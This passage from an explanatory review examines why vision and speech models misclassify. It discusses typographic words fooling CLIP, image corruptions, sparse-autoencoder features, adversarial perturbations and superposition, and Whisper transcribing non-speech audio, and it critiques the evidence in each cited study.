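Accuracy on the original images, without the added words, sets the upper limit for recovery. Silencing the heads recovers 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the words. Blurring the words recovers 79% to 90%, even though a blurred word hides as much of the object as a sharp one. Hiding part of the object can therefore explain at most about a fifth of the loss, and most of the loss comes from the word being legible.

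A legible word could still cause lost evidence in another way, by drawing a head's attention away from the object. But silencing a head cannot bring back information that the head failed to copy. If these heads had merely stopped passing on evidence for the object, setting their output to zero should not have helped. The improvement more likely comes from removing something that they added, which favours wrong-class activation. (The argument is not airtight, because later layers also respond to the change.)

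Hufe and colleagues also reduced the written word's influence by degrees, by shifting the class token's attention in these heads from the image patches to the class token itself. Shifting it back increased the word's influence. The approach also worked on a CLIP model for skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, added words lowered the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and silencing the heads raised it to 81.4%.

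Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, find such heads with a sparse transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features must predict the output of a later step instead of rebuilding their own input. Each feature reads from only one head. Liu and colleagues score the features in two ways, neither of which needs class labels:

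- The clarity score measures how similar the images that most activate a feature are to one another. Photographs of Siamese cats look alike, but photographs that have only some lettering in common do not, so a low score suggests a text feature.
- The text attribution score uses gradients on images with added words to estimate how much of a feature's activation comes from the patches with text.

They average these scores over each head's features, pick the heads that seem most specialized for text, and redirect the class token's attention in those heads away from the image patches. The dictionary helps choose the heads, but the intervention does not target individual features.

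Choosing heads by the clarity score raised average accuracy across five CLIP models from 55.1% to 69.9% on RTA-100, from 55.1% to 70.9% on PAINT and from 45.6% to 82.4% on the Materzyńska set. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by one point. The gains on RTA-100 and PAINT are much larger than those of Joseph and colleagues, but the final accuracy for a small model is similar. Liu and colleagues' smallest model reached 66.1% on RTA-100 and 67.3% on PAINT, while a larger one reached over 75% on both. This fits the suspicion that a small CLIP model makes many errors on these sets for reasons unrelated to text.

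As a control, Liu and colleagues silenced twenty random selections of the same number of late heads in each model. This changed accuracy on images with added words by between −5 and +8 points on average. Silencing the heads chosen by the clarity score gave higher accuracy than the best random selection in every model, though in one case by only 0.2 points.

The dictionary may not be needed to find the heads. Liu and colleagues compared several rankings of the heads with the effect of silencing each head alone. In the two models they examined, the rank correlations were 0.57 and 0.35 for the text attribution score, but 0.65 and 0.40 for a gradient method that used no dictionary. The clarity score, which depends on the features, reached 0.71 and 0.40.

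### A particular word or text in general

The 495 features that Joseph and colleagues suppressed could represent particular written words, such as "mouse", or text in general. Only features for particular words would be wrong-class activation in the strict sense. A general text feature belongs to no class, so it would have to cause the error indirectly, like the graininess feature in the earlier example.

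The selection method favours general features because it averages activation over all the altered images. If the misleading words are spread evenly over 100 classes, a feature that responds only to the word "mouse" is active on 1% of those images. It needs an activation of about 100 on that 1% to raise the overall average by 1, while a feature that responds to any text needs an activation of only 1.

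But a last-layer feature that responds equally to any written word cannot explain why CLIP chooses the word on the tag. It adds the same amount to the score for "mouse" whether the tag reads "mouse" or "banana". If every class appears equally often as the object and as the word, the feature's effects on the margin cancel out on average, and removing it should help little. The large gain on the Materzyńska set therefore suggests that some of the 495 features carry information about particular words. Step 4 may have added these features, or some features may respond to groups of words. Joseph and colleagues show that images with text activate the features, but they do not compare different words.

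The other two studies suggest that both descriptions are right, but at different levels. The heads respond to text in general. In the smallest model, the head that attends most to added words also attends to watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary photographs. Liu and colleagues replaced the words with scrambled letters and obtained almost the same ranking of heads in their smallest model, with a rank correlation of 0.98. (In that model, even a blank border gave a ranking that predicted the effect of silencing a head about as well, so some of its "text" heads may respond to borders of any kind.)

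Many features within the heads respond to particular words. Liu and colleagues put 100 different words on images and looked at the ten images that most activated each text feature. In the last layer of the smallest model, 69% of these features had the same word on at least half of their ten images. In a larger model, the figure was 49% to 78%, depending on the layer. A defence that used one average text direction per head failed, which Liu and colleagues attribute to these differences between words.

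A head probably attends to any text in the image and copies information about the particular word to the class token. Silencing the head would then remove information about the word "mouse" in the dog's picture, but also about words that CLIP should read. Hufe and colleagues found that such silencing reduced their smallest model's accuracy on a test of reading words in images from 55.5% to 25.0%.

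A more decisive test would suppress only the features for "mouse" in the picture of the dog. If those features caused the error, the score for "mouse" should fall and the label should return to "dog", while suppressing the features for "banana" should change nothing. The evidence for wrong-class activation is good for heads but incomplete for features, because none of the three studies reports this test.

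It also may not carry over to noise and blur, which don't add a word or other sign of a particular wrong class. Joseph and colleagues' procedure would also work on pairs of clean and noisy images, but it selects only features that become more active. Setting those to zero cannot restore features of the true class that the noise has weakened.

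## Noise, blur and other common image corruptions

Noise and blur don't add the name of a wrong class to the image, so it is less obvious why they should activate that class's features. Researchers usually study them with ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, two benchmarks that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. The benchmarks contain altered copies of ImageNet photographs and of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cat, dog, ship and truck. They cover 15 types of corruption, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression. Unlike adversarial perturbations, these corruptions do not target a particular network.

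ImageNet-C has five levels of severity for each type of corruption. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, puts a Gaussian blur with a σ of 2 pixels at about severity 2 on this scale. In each of the two vision-language models Erol tested, this blur turned 3 out of 100 correct answers into errors.

The benchmarks include a clean version of every corrupted image and several severity levels, so researchers can follow an error as it develops. Suppose a network starts to label a photograph of a cat "dog" as the severity rises. If the cause is wrong-class activation, the dog features should get stronger with severity. If the cause is lost evidence, only the cat features should change, so the new label should usually be the class that ranked second on the clean image, whatever the type of corruption.

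Photographs of cats normally produce similar activations, but corruption may also make those activations dissimilar. This is a property of the whole class, and it could occur under either account.

A direct test would compare SAE features on the clean and corrupted versions of the same misclassified images. None of the experiments described below does this. Some measure how corruption moves groups of images, but don't use an SAE. Others use an SAE, but on images from unfamiliar classes or in unfamiliar styles rather than on noisy or blurred images.

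### Classes that break up under noise

Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, clustered a network's activations to see how corruption affects its classes. They did not use an SAE or any other dictionary. Their main network was a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 layers. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, it classified 96% of test images correctly. The method works as follows:

1. Pass 200 images, 20 from each class, through the network and record the activations at one layer.
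2. Calculate the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every two images.
3. Start with each image in a cluster of its own.
4. Raise a distance threshold step by step, and merge two clusters as soon as an image in one is within the threshold of an image in the other.
5. Choose a threshold and compare the clusters with the true classes.

Two measures describe the result. Global purity is the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster, so it is low when clusters mix classes. Per-class purity is the share of a class's images that fall in the cluster that holds the most of them, averaged over the classes, so it is low when classes are split across clusters. If 20 cats form clusters of 12, 5 and 3 with no other animals in them, their global purity is 1 and their per-class purity is 0.6.

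The table shows some of the results for layer 11, the last layer (numbering starts at 0). Each row is an average over three samples of 200 images.

| Corruption | Severity | Clusters | Per-class purity | Global purity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 95.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 58 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 88.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 3 | 83 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 75.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 128 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 68.3% |
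| Motion blur | 5 | 94 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 81.8% |
| Fog | 5 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 75.8% |
| JPEG compression | 5 | 89 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 80.0% |

Global purity stayed between 0.92 and 0.96 for all four corruptions. It would have fallen if corruption had merged the classes, for example by putting noisy cats in clusters of dogs. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the network misclassified about 63 of the 200 images, but only about 10 images were in a cluster where another class was more common, so most of the misclassified images had not joined another class's cluster.

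Each class seems to keep a small core of images in one cluster, while nearly all the rest end up alone. A per-class purity of 0.37 means that the largest cluster of a class holds about 7 of its 20 images. That leaves roughly 126 images for the other 118 clusters, so nearly all of these images must be in clusters of their own. This differs slightly from Athreya and Rosen's description of the classes as shattering into several small clusters.

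The steady global purity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a cluster of one image is always pure, and Athreya and Rosen prove that splitting clusters can never lower this measure. If the images outside the cores are indeed each alone in a cluster, about 10 of the remaining 82 are in clusters made up mostly of another class, compared with about 8 of 177 without corruption. So there is some mixing, which the average over all images hides.

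Athreya and Rosen's method picks the threshold with the highest value of 0.7 × global purity + 0.3 × per-class purity, and they seem to have applied this rule separately to each corruption. Splitting classes can score higher than merging them under this rule. For example, 200 clusters of one image each score 0.715, but five clusters of two complete classes each score only 0.65. If noise brings the classes closer together, the rule will therefore select a stricter threshold, which keeps the classes apart but splits them into smaller clusters.

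This probably explains why another of their experiments seems to point the other way. They added milder Gaussian noise and followed the clusters over the whole range of thresholds. The classes merged sooner than on clean images, and in a two-dimensional projection, cats began to overlap with dogs and cars with trucks. Both results make sense if noise shrinks the distances between classes relative to the distances within them. The surviving cores show that the classes have not merged completely, but the clusters do not show whether an isolated cat has moved towards the dogs.

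A comparison between layers weakly suggests that noise removes evidence. On clean images, per-class purity is 0.23 at layer 9, 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11. Under the strongest noise, layer 11 reaches 0.37, between the clean values for layers 9 and 10. The noise may prevent the last layers from forming clusters more than it breaks up existing ones, perhaps because the evidence these layers normally collect is missing. Athreya and Rosen did not measure any features that would confirm this.

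Fragmentation does not fully determine the number of errors. Fog and motion blur at severity 5 each leave 94 clusters, with almost the same per-class purity, but accuracy is six points lower under fog.

Athreya and Rosen also tested a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 89.5% on clean images. Its accuracy fell to exactly 10.0% under both Poisson noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a tenth of the pixels black or white. Giving every image the same label would produce this accuracy, since the ten classes are equally common. If the network did so, the noise itself acted as evidence for one class, a plain case of wrong-class activation. This is only a guess, because Athreya and Rosen do not report which labels the network gave.

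### Variance collapse in CLIP

If noise adds a similar pattern to every image's activations, those activations should also become more alike. *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) found this in CLIP, again without an SAE. It used CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, and measured the between-class variance (the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean) and the within-class variance (the average squared distance of the images from their own class mean).

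The between-class and within-class variances both shrank as severity rose, for every type of corruption, which Bao and colleagues call variance collapse. Across 76 settings (15 corruptions at five severities, plus the clean images), the correlation with accuracy was 0.98 for the between-class variance and 0.86 for the within-class variance. These correlations are weak evidence about causes, because anything that gets steadily worse with severity will correlate with accuracy.

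Bao and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified model of two equally common classes, in which an image's vector has four separate parts. In the formulas below, M is the squared length of the class signal, and R is that of variation unrelated to the class, such as the background. The corruption adds a shift that is the same for every image, with squared length s²D, and random noise with squared length s²N, where s is the severity. CLIP then scales the vector to length 1, which gives

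between-class variance = M / (M + R + s²D + s²N)

within-class variance = (R + s²N) / (M + R + s²D + s²N)

For example, let M and R be 4, D be 6 and N be 2.

| Severity s | Between-class variance | Within-class variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

As s rises, the between-class variance always falls, but the within-class variance falls only if the shared shift is large enough compared with the random noise (R × D > M × N). Since both variances fell in practice, Bao and colleagues infer that common corruptions often shift all images in a shared direction.

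The falling ratio also reconciles these results with the broken-up clusters in *HOLE*. Images of the same class can move closer together and still fall into separate clusters, if the classes approach each other faster and the threshold becomes stricter to keep them apart. (The two studies used different networks, so this is a possible explanation that nobody has tested on either.)

In the model, the class signal M stays constant but becomes a smaller part of a longer vector. In the example, the vector's length before scaling grows by a factor of 2.2 between s = 0 and s = 2. An SAE applied to the vector before scaling could show the features of the true class at full strength, while one applied after scaling could show them at less than half strength. Whether the same image looks like a case of lost evidence might therefore depend on where the SAE is applied.

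This kind of dilution cannot cause an error by itself, because it does not change the sign of CLIP's margin. The label can change only if the shift or the noise favours one caption over another. A shared shift would favour the same captions on every image, much as the ResNet-50 may have given all noisy images one label, while random noise would favour different captions on different images. The variances do not distinguish between these cases.

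For the same reason, image vectors can crowd together without losing information. In Bao and colleagues' model, they do so while the class signal stays intact. *Uniformity First* (2025), by contrast, measures how evenly the image vectors of a corrupted dataset spread over the unit sphere, and treats a more even spread as a sign that they preserve more information about the input.

Their remedy gives some evidence that the class signal often survives in practice. While CLIP processes the corrupted images, they adjust the weights of its normalisation layers, which scale each coordinate, to increase the between-class variance, using CLIP's own predictions in place of the true labels. According to their theory, this raises the weight of the class signal and lowers that of the shift. They report that it consistently improved accuracy on several corruption benchmarks. If the method works as the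 theory describes, many of the misclassified images still contained enough evidence for the right class, but other components outweighed it.

### Class activation profiles

In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) used an SAE to describe the typical features of each class. They trained a TopK SAE on the class token of a ViT-B/16 that classifies ImageNet images. The SAE has 7,680 features, of which at most 128 are active for any image. For each class, they averaged each feature's activation over all training images of that class. These 7,680 averages make up the class activation profile, and the features with the highest averages are the core features of the class.

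Oh and colleagues took the top 5% of features (384) as the core of each class and found almost no overlap between most pairs of classes. They conclude that each class has its own distinct set of features. But the 1,000 classes each have 384 core features out of the same 7,680, so the average feature must be in the core of 50 classes. Two random sets of 384 would share only about 19 features, so a small overlap between pairs is expected. An active core feature of "plant pot" may therefore point to dozens of other classes too.

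They then gave the network photographs of things that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, though it still has to choose one. When it labelled such photographs "plant pot", the strongest core features of that class were clearly active, while those of "rosehip" were almost inactive. Photographs of real plant pots activated the same features more strongly. Their profile was also steeper than that of the unfamiliar images, with much of the activity in a few features.

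Oh and colleagues use this difference in shape to detect unfamiliar images. They take the top 15% of features in the profile of the predicted class, and divide each activation by the total so that they add up to 1. If pᵢ is the resulting share of feature i in the image and qᵢ is its share in the profile, the score is

p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the shares are identical. Suppose a profile has three core features with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An image that activates all three equally scores 0.24. An image that activates them in the profile's proportions but at half the strength scores zero, so the score would not reflect a loss of evidence that weakened all the core features by the same proportion.

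Oh and colleagues present the active core features as the mechanism of misclassification. But the network computes its label from the same class token that the SAE decomposes. Images labelled "plant pot" are those whose class token points towards "plant pot", so the features of that class are expected to be active. None of the 1,000 labels is correct for these images, so there are no true-class features that could have faded, and no clean counterparts of the images in which to look for them. They also did not ablate or restore any features to see whether the label would change.

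Detecting an unusual image is a different task from explaining an error. The network misclassifies about 19% of ordinary ImageNet test images. The detector is supposed to accept these misclassified images as familiar, and the results do not show that they depart from their profiles more than correctly classified images do. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepts 41% of unfamiliar ones. The best of the twelve methods in the main comparison, which uses distances between activations and no SAE, accepts 43%.

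Two other detectors use similar averages. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares an image's features with the average features of the predicted class at several layers, and flags the image if the mean cosine similarity is too low. The method in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (2026) includes an intervention that adds the main features of the predicted class to the class token and measures the change in that class's score. This shows how the network responds to more evidence for its answer, but not which existing features produced that answer.

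### SAE features on other altered images

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a possible cause of errors with a fire truck that CLIP labels "pickup truck". In the paper's drawing, which does not show measured activations, the features are correct but their weights are wrong. Features that both vehicles share, such as red paint, get too much weight, and the ladder gets too little.

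Their method, based on the same idea, fine-tunes CLIP but penalises features that were inactive on the same image in the original model, so training mainly changes the strength of features the network already uses. Morelli and colleagues report that it matches or exceeds the best earlier methods on ImageNet and on altered versions of it. This suggests that CLIP often has useful features for an image but weights them wrongly, although average accuracy cannot show whether this explains any particular error.

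Comparing features also depends on whether they still capture what the network uses when the input changes. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the outputs of three image models and on the SAE features of those outputs. They tested both sets of classifiers on four variants of ImageNet: new photographs, sketches, deliberately difficult photographs and artistic renditions. The SAE features gave higher accuracy in 5 of the 12 comparisons and lower in 7. With the model DINOv2, they raised accuracy on the difficult photographs from 58.2% to 61.8% but lowered it on the artistic renditions from 75.2% to 66.3%.

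The nine-point drop may mean that the dictionary misses part of what DINOv2 represents in paintings and sculptures. These tests did not include ImageNet-C, but if noise and blur have the same effect, a comparison of clean and corrupted images would have to include the reconstruction error e.

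## Adversarial perturbations and overlapping features

An adversarial perturbation, unlike noise or blur, is a change calculated to make a particular network misclassify an image, although people still see the original class. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes every pixel a little in the direction that most increases the network's error, and trims the total change whenever it exceeds a fixed limit. An older and weaker method, FGSM, makes only one such change.

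Random changes to an image do far less damage than adversarial ones. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, collected 10,000 images that a CLIP model classified correctly until an attack changed them slightly. The model still classified 98% of the images correctly with random noise added, although the paper does not specify how strong the noise was. The vision transformers they trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 89.1% accuracy on clean images, 77.2% under the common corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and 13.8% under PGD attacks.

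### How small changes add up

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that interference explains much of this vulnerability. If a later unit reads the dog feature by taking the inner product of the activations with the feature's direction, the reading is

dog feature's own activation + sum over the other features of (activation × overlap with the dog direction)

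On ordinary images this sum is small, and the network can learn a negative bias that cancels it. An attack can shift many features at once, each in the direction that raises the reading.

Suppose 50 features unrelated to dogs each have an overlap of 0.2 with the dog direction. If an attack raises each feature by 0.1, each adds 0.02 to the reading, and together they add 1.0, as much as a fully active dog feature, although the attack added no dog content. Noise that randomly shifts each of the same features up or down by 0.1 typically changes the reading by only √50 × 0.02, or about 0.14, because most of the contributions cancel. A bias of −0.5 would suppress the effect of the noise but only halve that of the attack.

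Interference is therefore a less likely cause of errors under random noise, unless the noise is much stronger or shifts many features the same way. Common corruptions could shift features this way, given the shared shift that Bao and colleagues inferred for them. In a deep network, each layer passes its false readings to the next, so the effect can grow with depth.

### Toy models tested in both directions

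*Toy Models of Superposition* reported that vulnerability to attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, but its authors hesitated to extend this to real networks. Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with a different attack. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them, varying the sparsity of the data to vary the amount of superposition. The attack changed inputs by 10% of their average length to increase the reconstruction error. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the networks stored features in pairs with opposite directions.

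New networks were trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs to test the other direction of causation. At the same sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension.

Neither result completely isolates superposition. Changing the sparsity also changes the data, though Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should make attacks harder, which would hide the effect rather than create it. Adversarial training may also change more than the overlap between features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* replicates the reduction in superposition but finds that adversarially trained networks drop more features entirely. Dropping a feature stops it from interfering with others, but the network also loses information.

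These toy networks reconstruct their inputs, but Stevinson and colleagues built one that classifies them. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the network must compress the input into a few neurons and then pick the class with the most evidence. Because the true class is defined as the one with the most evidence, they could check that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

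| Accuracy under attack | 1 class per neuron | 2 classes per neuron | 3 classes per neuron | 4 classes per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 neurons | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 neurons | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The table suggests that crowding affects robustness more than any difficulty added by having more classes. The network with 10 classes in five neurons is far more robust than the one with 8 classes in two neurons. This is good evidence that superposition can cause adversarial errors.

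The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the final layer of their vision transformers and used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the other classes. One attack that changed the model's prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two neurons in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten.

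But widening the layer from two neurons to ten, which greatly reduced the overlap, hardly protected the network. Accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two neurons and 13.8% with ten, even though clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Overlap in the final layer affected the attacks' side effects, but most of the wider network's vulnerability must have another source, possibly superposition in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

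### SAE loss in robust ImageNet networks

Gorton and Lewis also studied four ResNet18 classifiers trained on ImageNet. One had ordinary training (level 0), and the others had adversarial training with perturbations of length up to 1, 3 or 5. Since nobody knows the true features of such a network, they trained SAEs on the outputs of its four main stages and used the reconstruction loss as a measure of superposition. They give three reasons why more superposition should raise the loss:

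- A dictionary of fixed size has more features to cover.
- More features are active on each image, but the SAE can use only a few.
- Crowded directions make it harder to tell a feature from its neighbours.

TopK SAEs that kept 8, 16 or 32 features had a lower loss on the more robust networks at the same k. The researchers standardised the activations first, so a difference in scale is unlikely to explain this.

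They write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the loss. The activations of robust networks may vary along fewer directions. Standardising changes the scale of activations but not the correlations between neurons, and strong correlations would let a few features capture more of the variance, however much the features overlap. Principal component analysis could test this. If its loss with a fixed number of components fell as much as the SAE's, the lower SAE loss would be weak evidence about superposition.

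Even if the proxy is sound, the experiment shows only that adversarial training reduces superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not directly change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on the network's robustness.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained a more mixed result with another SAE-based measure. They calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs and define the number of effective features as

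F = exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − …)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

In their small networks, adversarial training increased F by up to a factor of two on tasks with two classes and lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers but grew up to fourfold in the deep ones. This growth disappeared when they cut the network to a quarter of its width. They conclude that adversarial training adds features in networks with spare capacity and removes them in networks without it.

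This could reconcile the two papers, because distinguishing 1,000 ImageNet classes is harder for a ResNet18 than distinguishing ten CIFAR-10 classes. However, the papers also use different measures. F measures how many features a network uses, but not how much their directions overlap, so a network's features could become more numerous yet interfere less with its decisions. Bereska and colleagues advise against treating F as a literal count, because it depends on the SAE's settings. Their results still show that robust networks do not always have less superposition.

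### Which features attacks activate

If attacks work through interference, they should activate many features slightly. Gorton and Lewis counted active features in ResNet18 on 100,000 images per condition. A TopK SAE would fix the number of active features in advance, so the counts presumably come from the SAEs they trained with an L1 penalty.

| Layer | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
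| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage, as the interference account predicts. But an SAE might activate extra features on any input unlike its training data, and a comparison with random noise would help rule this out. Gorton and Lewis did not check which classes the 225 additional features belong to, or whether features of the true class became weaker, so the count is compatible with both the activation of wrong-class features and the loss of evidence for the true class.

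Stevinson and colleagues did include random noise in an exploratory comparison of SAE features in CLIP, again without sorting the features by class. Their check of the SAE is more informative about the cause of the errors. When they replaced the last layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, 89% of the attacked images were still misclassified, compared with 14% of the clean ones. The replacement removes the reconstruction error e, so for most attacked images the features alone were enough to produce a wrong answer.

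### Fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a rival explanation, which Gorton and Lewis answer in their title. They use "feature" to mean a pattern in the input, not a direction in activation space. A pattern is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation the attacker is allowed to make. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that image datasets contain many patterns that are useful but not robust. On this account, an attack that makes a network classify a cat as a dog adds a faint pattern that does help to identify dogs, although people cannot see it.

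Their main experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a random target class for each training image.
2. Perturb the image until a standard network assigns it to that class.
3. Relabel the image with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary ones.

Most of the new labels look wrong to a person. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet was 87.9%.

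Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the perturbations also contain faint traces of robust patterns, which could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. A second version of the experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues gave all images of one class the same wrong label, is less open to this objection. If every cat was labeled "dog", for example, a network that relied on visible patterns would classify ordinary cats as dogs, but accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet.

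Gorton and Lewis propose instead that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. This explanation requires the old and new networks to arrange their features in similar ways. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, correlations in the data could produce this similarity. Attacks designed for one network succeeded on another 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 98% of the time when strong correlations forced both networks into the same arrangement. The relabelling experiment therefore doesn't show which of the two explanations is correct.

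Fragile patterns could also explain the lower SAE loss. Adversarial training discourages a network from using such patterns, which would leave it with fewer features to represent. The network could become more robust because it stops using them, with the reduction in superposition as a side effect.

Both causes may well exist. Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) constructed adversarial examples that reflect a particular classifier's errors rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes are possible. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use fragile patterns from "adversarial bugs" that do not. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are useful enough to count as real features.

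### What an active dog feature means

If interference caused the error, an active dog feature does not show that the image contained anything specific to dogs. An SAE can hide the interference by replacing the many features that changed with a single dog feature. In the earlier example, suppose the 50 features overlap with one another only because each overlaps with the dog direction. Listing all 50 at 0.1 describes the change in the network's activations exactly, but the feature activations add up to 5. A single dog feature at 1.0 accounts for 68% of the squared length of the change, while any one of the 50 accounts for about 6%. Both the L1 penalty and the TopK rule therefore favour the dog feature, and much of the remaining change may end up in the reconstruction error.

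Restoring the dog feature to its clean value would then correct the label, and the error would look like ordinary wrong-class activation. This would show that the change along the dog direction caused the misclassification, but not what produced that change. To find out, researchers could undo the many small changes in an earlier layer and see whether the dog feature becomes inactive. They could also check whether features for fur or a snout are active too, as they would be for a photograph of a dog. Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues report such a test.

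## Speech recognisers that hear words in noise

An image classifier must label every photograph, but a speech recogniser should return an empty transcript when a recording contains no speech. Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, often writes fluent sentences instead. This error, which researchers call hallucination, is a false detection, close to misclassifying non-speech as speech.

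Two of the earlier accounts apply here with little change: wrong-class activation, in which speech features become active on noise, and lost evidence, in which features of noise or silence are too weak to mark the recording as containing no speech. Researchers have no clean pair to compare, because a recording of a siren is not a corrupted version of another recording. They instead compare the non-speech recordings that Whisper transcribes with those it correctly rejects.

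### How Whisper turns sound into text

Whisper is a transformer with an encoder and a decoder. It processes audio in 30-second segments and pads shorter recordings with silence. The encoder turns each segment into 1,500 vectors, one for each 20-millisecond frame. The decoder then generates the text one token at a time, based on the encoder's vectors and the tokens already generated.

The decoder also estimates whether the segment contains speech by assigning a probability to a special no-speech token. By default, Whisper discards the text only if this probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the generated tokens is below −1. Whisper therefore keeps a false transcript that the decoder generates with high confidence, even if the no-speech probability is high.

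Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of internet audio whose transcripts nobody had checked by hand. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out that silence, noise or music in such data may be paired with arbitrary text, so the model can learn to connect non-speech with sentences.

The sentences Whisper produces support this explanation. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran the large-v3 version of Whisper on 301,317 recordings without speech and got text for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of these transcripts were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching", as one would expect from a model trained on video subtitles. Some outputs reflect the sound, such as "meow" or "woof". But in most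 cases the encoder probably has no feature for the words that appear, and the error to look for is that it classifies the sound as speech.

How often Whisper produces text from noise also depends on the length of the recording. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 recordings, Whisper produced text for 52% of them at 1 second, 12% at 10 seconds and 62% at 30 seconds. It often produced different text for the same sound at different lengths.

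### Steering the features of false detections

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper and HuBERT, a speech model trained to predict masked stretches of audio. The analysis mostly covers small, 12-layer versions of both models. Each SAE has 6,144 features, about 50 of them active per frame, and was trained on nearly 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Some features respond to events such as laughter or sneezing.

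The paper reports that over 50% of the features recur when an SAE is retrained from another random seed. The published comparison covers only HuBERT, where the share on recorded speech ranges from 7% in the first layer to 70% in the tenth. On environmental sounds, it never exceeds 44% in the layers listed. The 50% figure is therefore weak evidence that Whisper's features recur on noise.

Another of their headline results is that erasing a concept takes 19% to 27% of the features, but only the 19% measures how many must be removed to erase the concept tested, the vowel "A". The researchers used recordings of five people saying letters of the alphabet. They removed features in order of how well each distinguished "A", and retrained a classifier on the rest after each removal. With 1,152 features (19%) gone, the classifier could hardly recognise "A". The other vowels remained recognisable until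 more than 27% were gone, so the 27% is the point where the damage spreads to them.

Even that number depends on the classifier. One that penalised large weights could no longer recognise the vowel after 160 to 400 features were removed. Yet one or two of the best features were enough to recognise a vowel. A feature can thus be an excellent indicator of a sound while hundreds of others carry the same information, so ablating it might change nothing.

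To reduce Whisper's false detections of speech, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues labelled a non-speech recording as a false detection if Whisper gave it a no-speech probability below 0.5. They fitted a logistic regression to predict this label from the SAE features and selected the 100 features with the largest absolute weights. On new recordings, they lowered the selected features that predicted a false detection and raised those that predicted a correct rejection. As a baseline, they steered the raw activations along the difference between the mean activations for false detections and correct rejections.

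The table also gives the word error rate (WER) on a standard set of audiobook recordings. WER is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

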